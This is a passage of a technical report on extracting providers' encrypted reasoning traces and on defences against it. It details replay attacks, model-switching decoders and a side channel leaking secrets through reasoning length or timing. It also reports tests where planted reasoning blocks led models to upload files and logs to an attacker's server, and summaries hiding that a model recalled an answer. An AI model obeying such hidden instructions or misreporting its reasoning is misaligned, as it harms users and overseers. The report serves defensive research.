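- Non-replay (P4): the server never accepts the same block twice, within a session or across sessions.

Preserving the order of blocks through compaction takes little overhead, but preserving full integrity takes more, so the researchers promise full integrity only for unbroken runs of surviving blocks. Leak monitoring is separate from the cryptography and works after the damage is done. A search for word-for-word matches would also miss a reworded trace.

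Non-replay conflicts with a stateless API, because the customer resends the old blocks at every turn. If each turn produces one block, the request for turn 2 contains block 1, and the request for turn 3 contains blocks 1 and 2. A server that accepted each block only once would reject an honest customer at turn 3, when block 1 arrives for the second time.

For n turns, the total number of blocks sent is

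n(n − 1)/2

The published sessions that Panfilov and colleagues scanned averaged about 47 blocks. If each turn produces one block and the client resends every old one, it sends 1,081 blocks over 47 turns, of which 1,035 are repeats. Leaving out old blocks would reduce the repeats, and Anthropic's documentation from 2025 allowed this outside tool use. But the predecessor check then fails unless the provider stores the hashes itself.

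A weaker form of the rule could let customers resend old blocks but continue from any given point only once. The server would record the newest block in each request it answered and reject any later request with the same newest block. Ordinary conversations would still work, but a customer whose connection failed could not retry the request, and nobody could branch a conversation, even though the appendix explicitly supports branching.

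Either form also requires the provider to remember which blocks customers have used. *Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents* (2026), which covers agents' permissions rather than reasoning, reaches the same conclusion about replays. In its scheme, a gateway stores a one-time number from every request it accepts and rejects any request that reuses one. The gateway needs this record because the cryptography ties the number to the request but can't show whether the number is new.

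Even under the weaker rule, attackers would still get the one use they need. Customers who want to decode their own trace can use the first continuation for the transcription request. In a published log, the last block is usually still unused, because the session ended before it was sent back to the server. If the user's final request was to clean up the log, that block may list the secrets to remove.

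### Which check rejects which replay

Suppose user A received a block at turn 5 of session 1. The table shows what each check would do on its own if that block were sent back to the server in different ways. It assumes the server can tell which session a request belongs to, and the model stays the same unless the row lists a change.

| How the block comes back | User check | Session check | Predecessor check | Model check |
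|---|---|---|---|---|
| A sends it in the next turn of session 1 | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts |
| A sends it alone in a new session | Accepts | Rejects | Rejects | Accepts |
| B sends it alone in a new session | Rejects | Rejects | Rejects | Accepts |
| A switches to a cheaper model within session 1 | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts | Rejects |
| A replays the whole of session 1 | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts |
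| A replays the whole of session 1 to a cheaper model | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts | Rejects |
| B replays the whole of session 1 | Rejects | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts |

User binding stops strangers from decoding published blocks. It is the only one of the four checks that does so reliably, because a published log usually contains the whole session, with every predecessor in place. (In the researchers' equation, the link itself includes the user's identity, so user binding is built into the chain.)

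Binding a block to its session and its predecessor stops an attacker from replaying a single captured block, unless it is the first block of a session. This would have stopped the attack as Panfilov and colleagues ran it, which moved a block into a new session by itself.

Neither kind of binding stops customers who ask a strong model a question and then switch to a weaker model in the same session, because they own the block, the session matches and everything before the block is still there. Hashing the earlier messages doesn't help either, since the request for a transcript comes after the block and leaves those messages unchanged. Only model binding, or a decoder model that refuses the request, prevents this. Panfilov and colleagues did not test this conclusion, which is inferred from the design.

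They concede that chaining alone does not stop an attacker from replaying an entire earlier conversation in order and getting a compatible decoder model to transcribe it. They argue that chaining still makes an attack considerably harder, because the attacker needs the full session, and that this is enough to defeat large-scale extraction from single blocks.

The argument is sound for someone who has found one stray block, but weak for a rival developer who wants training data. The rival can ask each question in a new session, so the full session is one question, one block and one answer. The rival already has all three, so meeting the chain's requirements takes no extra work.

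### What model binding would add

Model binding works like user binding, with the source model's name in the associated data. The server compares that name with the model the customer has now requested. Panfilov and colleagues recommend this kind of isolation in the main part of their paper, with the server rejecting any block from a different model version. In their appendix, however, they promise that customers can still move to a cheaper model mid-conversation, and note that the chain never has to refer to the model that produced an earlier part of an unrelated branch. A provider can't fully adopt both proposals, because the attack needs the same switch between models that honest customers want.

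One compromise is to let reasoning move only from weaker to stronger models. Anthropic's *Release notes* describe such a rule for Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. Both models can process reasoning from other Claude models, but when a conversation moves from either one to a different model, the API drops the reasoning blocks that Fable or Mythos produced. The request still succeeds, and the conversation continues without that reasoning. This most affects customers who start a task on an expensive model and finish it on a cheaper one.

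### What the checks cost other customers

If the check covers old messages, a customer's program can no longer edit them freely. With the two Claude models just mentioned, a request that sends back a block after such an edit produces an error. Anthropic expects compaction by customers' own programs to be the most common reason existing software has to change.

Branching is easier to preserve. In the design by Panfilov and colleagues, a new branch inherits the original conversation's hashes up to the point where they split, then adds its own. The server would accept several continuations of the same history, so it couldn't treat a second continuation as a sign of an attack.

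User binding can stop a person with two identities from resuming their own session. The customer who started the *Codex App* thread reached the usage limit while using OpenAI's programming agent through a ChatGPT login. After switching to an API key, the customer could not resume the session because the organisation's identifier no longer matched. Pasting the visible text into a new session worked, but some of the context was lost. A provider could reduce such failures by letting customers link their accounts, but each link would also let more people replay a block.

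A further requirement is technical. The tag protects the identifiers and hashes only if the server never uses the same nonce twice with one key. In AES-GCM, which Anthropic may use, a repeated nonce can reveal how two texts differ and help an attacker forge tags. Forged tags would defeat every kind of binding. Green thought that the 12-byte (96-bit) nonces in Anthropic's blocks were probably a bit too short. If the server draws them at random, the chance of a repeat among q blocks is approximately

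q² / 2⁹⁷

The chance that two blocks share a nonce is about 1 in 160,000 for a trillion blocks under one key, and about 6% for 100 trillion. Panfilov and colleagues want the server to ensure that each nonce is unique before it issues the block, because all customers appear to share a key. Changing the key regularly would also help, since the block count restarts with each new key.

### Blocks that people have already published

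None of these checks can protect old blocks, because old blocks don't include a user or session. Adding that information now would change the associated data, and the tag would no longer match. The only remedy Panfilov and colleagues see for the 6,708 published sessions they scanned is for the provider to retire every key it used before the fix and refuse any block that depends on those keys.

Retiring a key works even without the new binding. It makes published blocks useless to everyone, including their owners, who can no longer resume old sessions with the reasoning intact. But every service that accepts the blocks has to stop using the key, and Microsoft's Azure service still lacked the fix when Javaheri and colleagues wrote their paper.

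Companies may have large archives of paused work, so Panfilov and colleagues suggest a transition period with a fixed end. Until then, the server accepts both old and new blocks, and customers can submit archived conversations to have the blocks reissued in the new format. After that, the server rejects any blocks still in the old format. A long transition is convenient for customers, but it also gives attackers more time to use old blocks. Ending general acceptance early and keeping only the reissuing service would shorten that time.

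Panfilov and colleagues want the provider to confirm, before it reissues old blocks, that the requesting account owns the original session, but those blocks don't record an owner. The provider would have to consult other records, and for customers with zero data retention it may have none. If it accepted a copy of the conversation as proof, anyone who downloaded a published log could claim the session, and the provider would bind the victim's reasoning to the attacker's account. If the provider can't establish who owned a session, it should refuse to reissue the blocks and let the customer continue from the visible text.

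## What do other defences add, and what stays open?

Binding each block to its owner leaves two gaps. Customers can still have a weaker model transcribe their own traces unless the provider also binds blocks to models, and blocks issued before the change carry no record of their owner. Panfilov and colleagues therefore propose further defences, some of which keep the trace away from the customer, while others detect, stop or refuse a transcription.

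### Storing the trace on the provider's servers

The provider can keep each trace in its own database and send the customer only a random identifier. The customer returns the identifier with the next request, and the server looks up the trace. Published logs would then contain no encrypted reasoning. Panfilov and colleagues argue that this design rules out replay and extraction altogether.

That holds only if the server also checks who is asking. Anyone can copy an identifier from a published log as easily as a block, and customers could still send their own identifiers to a weaker model. Storage does make these checks easier, because the server can record which session a trace belongs to and how often a customer has used it. The server can also delete a stored trace, whereas it can't delete a block saved on someone else's computer.

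The drawbacks that Panfilov and colleagues mention are extra storage and a much more complex API. The text itself takes up little space. Suppose a provider handles a billion requests a day, each with a trace of 2,000 tokens at four bytes per token:

10⁹ × 2,000 × 4 bytes = 8 terabytes a day

Keeping 30 days of traces would take 240 terabytes, which is not much for a company of this size. Customers with zero data retention are a harder problem, because they chose a service that keeps nothing. OpenAI already stores reasoning by default in its main API, so it still needs blocks mainly for these customers.

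### Deleting the trace after each response

A provider could avoid both storage and blocks by deleting the trace as soon as the model has responded, which would leave another model nothing to transcribe. Panfilov and colleagues note that several providers support this and that recent Qwen models have a setting for it. Deletion would also stop EchoCoT, the attack through tool messages. It never succeeded when the original reasoning was removed after the first tool call. An attacker could still try to get the model to include its reasoning in the same response.

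This would mainly hinder agents, which would have to continue after every tool call without the reasoning that led to it. A milder version would keep the trace until the task is finished, but the provider would again need a database or a block to hold it while the customer's program runs a tool. A block that expired after a day would at least be useless in a log published a week later, but customers could not resume sessions more than a day old with the reasoning intact.

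### Revoking blocks and detecting replays

The provider can also revoke individual blocks after suspicious use. Panfilov and colleagues expect users to hardly notice this, but that depends on what the provider revokes. Rejecting a list of specific blocks affects only their owners, but retiring a key affects every customer if they all share one, as Green inferred.

Such a list would take up about 10 megabytes if it stored a 32-byte hash for each of the 315,320 blocks that the researchers decoded from public logs. A provider could download the same logs and reject those blocks without waiting to retire its old keys. The list would miss blocks in stolen private logs, and revocation cannot protect a secret that someone has already read.

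Panfilov and colleagues suggest detecting replays by looking for accounts that rapidly submit the same block in unrelated sessions or cause unusually many decryption errors. Repeated submissions would expose an attacker who needs dozens of attempts per trace, as the researchers sometimes did with GPT models. Decryption errors would expose an attacker who alters blocks, as Green did, but replaying an intact block causes no such errors. The operators of the July campaign against OpenAI sent only about four requests per account at the campaign's peak. If each request used a different block, neither signal would have appeared in any single account.

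The provider would therefore have to look for patterns across accounts, which Javaheri and colleagues call a batch-level defence. They argue that a single request is often ambiguous, because a researcher and a rival developer may ask for the same proof, and leaving out steps would harm both. From public reports, they infer that existing batch-level defences probably detect attacks only after they happen. Real-time detection is difficult when attackers spread requests over many accounts and locations.

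Javaheri and colleagues still think developing such defences is very important. Among defences that act on one response at a time, they consider restrictions on particular subjects sensible. Anthropic's safeguards stop Claude Fable 5 from answering cybersecurity questions, which reportedly foiled a rival's attempt to use distillation to improve its own model's cyber skills. The restriction also affects customers who do legitimate security work.

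### Checking the output

The server has the trace in readable form while the decoder model is writing, so it can compare the model's output with the trace and block passages that match. OpenAI appears to have had such a filter in July, when its API blocked some of the researchers' transcripts, but the researchers still recovered traces through GPT-5.6 Luna. Tom's Hardware reports that OpenAI has since added checks that detect and hold streamed output that might expose reasoning.

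Applications often stream an answer, displaying it while the model is still writing. The server can't take back text it has already sent, so it has to delay the output long enough to recognise a match. If it holds back 100 tokens and the model writes 100 tokens per second, every answer starts a second late.

The filter also has to allow some matches, because a model may draft a paragraph or a piece of code in its reasoning and then use it unchanged in the answer. A filter that reacts to short matches will block legitimate answers, but one that reacts only to long matches may miss a password, which is only a few tokens long. It would also miss a paraphrase, which might be enough for a rival to train a model on, since small student models learned about as well from expanded summaries as from full traces.

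### Training every model to refuse

Panfilov and colleagues want providers to train their models to recognise and refuse requests to transcribe hidden reasoning, even when the block is valid. This would help where binding can't, when customers send their own blocks to a model that is allowed to process them. The researchers describe this training as future work.

Refusal training has to cover every model that can process the blocks, including old and cheap ones that the provider has little other reason to update. It may be easier to retire such a model or stop sending it other models' reasoning. The training can also make a model less helpful, because people have good reasons to ask how it reached an answer, and the model has to explain this without copying the trace.

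In OpenAI's internal tests, GPT-6.2 Astra revealed its reasoning far less often than GPT-6 Astra had with its original safeguards, which suggests that a provider can make extraction much harder. Because these are different models, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of refusal training.

The table compares how well the defences protect against four kinds of leak. The entries are inferences from how each defence works, because Panfilov and colleagues did not test their proposals.

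| Defence | Stranger decodes a published block | Customer has a weaker model decode their own trace | Model copies its own trace | Length or response time reveals a secret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Storage on the server | Stops it if the server checks the account | Stops it if the server checks the model | No effect | No effect |
| Deletion after each response | Stops it for new traces | Stops it | Stops it in later responses only | No effect |
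| Revocation | Stops it for blocks on the list | Little effect | No effect | No effect |
| Replay detection | Limits large-scale use | Limits large-scale use | Little effect | May reveal repeated requests |
| Output checks | Block long exact copies | Block long exact copies | Block long exact copies | No effect |
| Refusal training | Makes it harder | Makes it harder | Makes it harder | Little effect |

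### What the providers changed

All the model providers acknowledged the report from Panfilov and colleagues, who could not launch the same attacks afterwards. By August 2026, the researchers could no longer reproduce their comparison of transcript lengths either. These failed attempts do not show which defences the providers had adopted or whether a modified attack would succeed. According to Thairath Online, Panfilov said that the same technique still exposed some traces and that a complete fix would require overhauling the API's structure.

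Anthropic's public statement was also cautious, since the company had only begun building its short-term mitigations. The Indian Express reports that its spokesperson, Michael Aciman, denied that the researchers had accessed Anthropic's infrastructure or recovered encryption keys or personal data from its systems. His denial is consistent with the researchers' findings, because the attack needs no key and the personal data came from logs that users had published.

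OpenAI gave further details on 30 September, according to Tom's Hardware. It had closed a path that let someone with another user's encrypted reasoning replay it and recover the contents, and had strengthened protection of hidden reasoning across users, workspaces, organisations and model families. These changes address the same problems as user and model binding, though Tom's Hardware does not report how OpenAI implemented them.

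OpenAI said it still needed to extend the protections to versions of its models hosted by partners and add checks against attacks through tool output. It shared its findings with the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, and through government channels. It warned that other systems with "portable or replayable reasoning artifacts" might face related risks.

A provider's own API may be secure while an attacker gets the same reasoning through a reseller. Javaheri and colleagues got all their decoded traces, from both OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, through Microsoft's Azure service, which still lacked the fix in September. Google had already blocked the attack on Gemini. The researchers informed Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft before submitting the paper.

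Anthropic and OpenAI now also restrict which models can read their newest models' reasoning. These restrictions don't protect the reasoning of older models, which may contain just as many of a customer's secrets. The evidence for a restriction at Google comes from the researchers whose attack stopped working.

### The limit that encryption cannot remove

A model must be able to read its reasoning to continue from it, however strong the encryption is. Panfilov and colleagues conclude that encrypted reasoning can only be "semi-hidden" unless the model resists every attempt at extraction. They advise users never to treat a block of encrypted reasoning as confidential storage.

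Even an honest answer reveals something about the trace. If the answer were the same whatever the trace contained, there would be no reason to send the trace back. Information theory limits how much one response can reveal:

I(P; Y) ≤ H(Y)

I(P; Y), the information that the response Y reveals about the trace P, can't exceed H(Y), the total information in the response. A yes-or-no answer can reveal at most one bit, so a provider could in principle limit leaks by keeping responses very short. But customers want whole programs and reports, which can be longer than the trace. The provider therefore has to rely on the model, and any output filter, to keep a copy of the reasoning out of the response.

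### What length and response time reveal

A model can leak a secret without writing any of it in the answer. In *Let’s talk about encrypted reasoning*, Green describes a side channel, meaning a leak through some measurable effect of a process rather than its output. He gave an application a secret in its instructions and told the model never to reveal it. The attack then recovers one bit at a time:

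1. The attacker's request makes the model do a short calculation in its hidden reasoning if the bit is 0, and a very long one if it is 1.
2. The visible answer is the same in both cases, so the model appears to obey its instructions.
3. The attacker measures the length of the encrypted block, the reported number of reasoning tokens or the response time.
4. A short measurement indicates a 0 and a long one indicates a 1.

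Green tested this on one byte, with ten trials for each of its eight bits. Across the 80 trials, the amount of reasoning revealed the bits. Response time gave a very similar signal, so the attack should also work through many chat applications that don't show blocks or token counts. Green presents the results as charts and does not state an error rate.

Repeating a measurement makes it more reliable. For example, if each trial identified the bit correctly 90% of the time and the errors were independent, a majority vote over nine trials would be wrong about once in 1,100 cases.

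The method is slow. At eight bits per character and ten trials per bit, a 20-character password would take 1,600 requests, and a 40,000-character reasoning trace would take 3.2 million. The side channel is therefore a much greater threat to short secrets, such as a password in an application's instructions, than to reasoning that a rival might want to collect.

Better encryption does not close this channel. A provider could pad every block to the same length, but the token count and the response time would still vary. Hiding the token count would make bills harder to check, and total usage might still reveal it. To hide the response time, the server would have to delay every short answer until a long one could have finished.

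Green suggests that models may need a "policy gate" to decide, before any reasoning starts, whether to reason about a secret. He adds that this decision often requires reasoning itself. A simpler option for application developers is to keep passwords out of the model's instructions.

### The case for hiding reasoning

One argument for hiding reasoning is that it helps protect against distillation. Anthropic reported in February that Moonshot, in a later phase of its distillation campaign, had tried to extract and reconstruct Claude's reasoning traces. If Anthropic's account is right, at least one rival considers the traces worth the effort.

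It is less clear how well hiding the trace protects a model. Javaheri and colleagues conclude that a defence probably fails if it leaves enough information to reconstruct an approximate trace, as the providers' summaries do. OpenAI's internal study of cybersecurity skills suggests that hiding does protect, but it did not test expanded summaries. Hiding the trace may therefore raise a rival's costs without preventing distillation. Javaheri and colleagues still see some use in summaries, because an attacker has to process them further and they can hide passwords and API keys.

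The other argument concerns hazardous content, which may remain in reasoning that providers leave untrained so they can monitor it. Panfilov and colleagues tested whether a hidden trace could contain what the answer withholds. They adapted a question about stealing cars from HarmBench, a set of harmful requests used to test models, and gave it to Claude Opus 4.8. The visible answer contained only advice to manufacturers on preventing theft. The hidden trace, which Haiku 4.5 decoded, discussed which makes of car were easy to steal and why.

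This is a single example on a subject widely covered in the news, so it is weak evidence of serious danger. The same could happen with more dangerous subjects, though, and the mechanism supports the providers' argument. If models may think freely about harmful topics, someone has to keep the results from people who would misuse them. A provider could do that by withholding only the traces that a classifier flags as hazardous, although the classifier would sometimes be wrong.

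Ronacher (2026), in *What Is Reasoning*, gives a more practical reason. He writes that users have complained about hidden traces, but that the readable traces of open-weight models can be long and confusing. He thinks this is probably a good reason to separate traces from what users normally see. An application can do that by collapsing the trace, so this reason does not support encrypting it.

### What users lose

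Customers can't check what a block contains about them. Panfilov and colleagues want providers to at least disclose when personal information enters hidden reasoning and explain how they protect it. In their view, a design that hides users' own data from them but lets third parties extract it "provides neither privacy nor security".

Customers also can't see whether a block contains instructions from someone else. In one test, the researchers had OpenAI's o4-mini reason about an instruction to copy presentation files to an outside server. They replayed the resulting block to GPT-5.6 Sol and asked for a script to add a slide to a presentation. The script added the slide and uploaded the file to the attacker's server.

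In a second test, the researchers planted a block from Haiku 4.5 near the end of a long automated research run by Claude Opus 4.7. When Opus continued from there, it kept a log of its research methods and uploaded it to the attacker's server after every change. In both tests, the readable part of the conversation contained no trace of the instruction. User binding would stop a stranger's block from working, but customers still could not inspect the blocks in their own sessions.

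### When the summary misleads

Customers can often read only a summary of a model's reasoning, and the summary may leave out the most important part. Panfilov and colleagues give an example from AIME 2025, a problem about the smallest possible sum of distances from a point to the corners of a pentagon. According to Anthropic's summary, Opus 4.8 began with the law of cosines, calculated two lengths and looked for a pattern. In the decoded trace, Opus first recognises a known competition problem and gives the correct answer, 60, before calculating the lengths. It also tries to recall the official solution and wrongly attributes the problem to a 2019 exam.

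The two lengths calculated in the summary also appear in the trace. But a reader of the summary would think Opus worked the answer out, when it seems to have remembered it. That matters to anyone who uses the problem to measure mathematical ability. In another decoded trace, for a geometry problem about six points on a line, Opus 4.8 also starts with the correct answer, 468, and then verifies it.

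The researchers report a "considerable number" of unfaithful summaries but no rate. Their evidence also depends on accurate transcripts, for example on whether Haiku correctly copied the opening lines in the pentagon problem. The provider has the original traces, so it could measure how often its summaries omit a recalled answer.

Summaries can also make reasoning look more orderly than it was. The decoded GPT traces include barely legible passages, and a summary in clear sentences hides this from the customer. A customer who relies on the summary to supervise a model may trust reasoning they would question if they could read the original.

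### Opening the traces of older models

Panfilov and colleagues suggest that providers consider eventually disabling the encryption of reasoning for older models no longer at the frontier. Many users could then look for misleading or dangerous reasoning, work that now depends on a small group of safety researchers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet is a partial precedent, since it returned its full reasoning to API customers.

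Older and smaller models can still be worth copying. Javaheri and colleagues cite the September advisory by US government agencies as evidence that distillation campaigns have targeted smaller commercial models, including some used in the paper's own experiments. A rival may choose such a model because it is cheap to query and still better than the rival's own. If the chosen model's traces were open, the rival would not need to decode them.

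This objection weakens as open-weight models improve. Once a freely available model with readable reasoning performs as well as the old commercial model, a rival has less to gain from the commercial model's traces. A provider could therefore wait until then to reveal them.

Delaying publication would not make hazardous content safe, because dangerous information stays dangerous after the model that wrote it is out of date. A provider that expects to publish its models' reasoning traces might also train the models to write presentable reasoning, which would make the traces less useful for monitoring.

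The provider should also return readable reasoning only for future requests. If it made old blocks readable too, it would expose the API keys, passwords and addresses in logs that users had published believing nobody could read the blocks.
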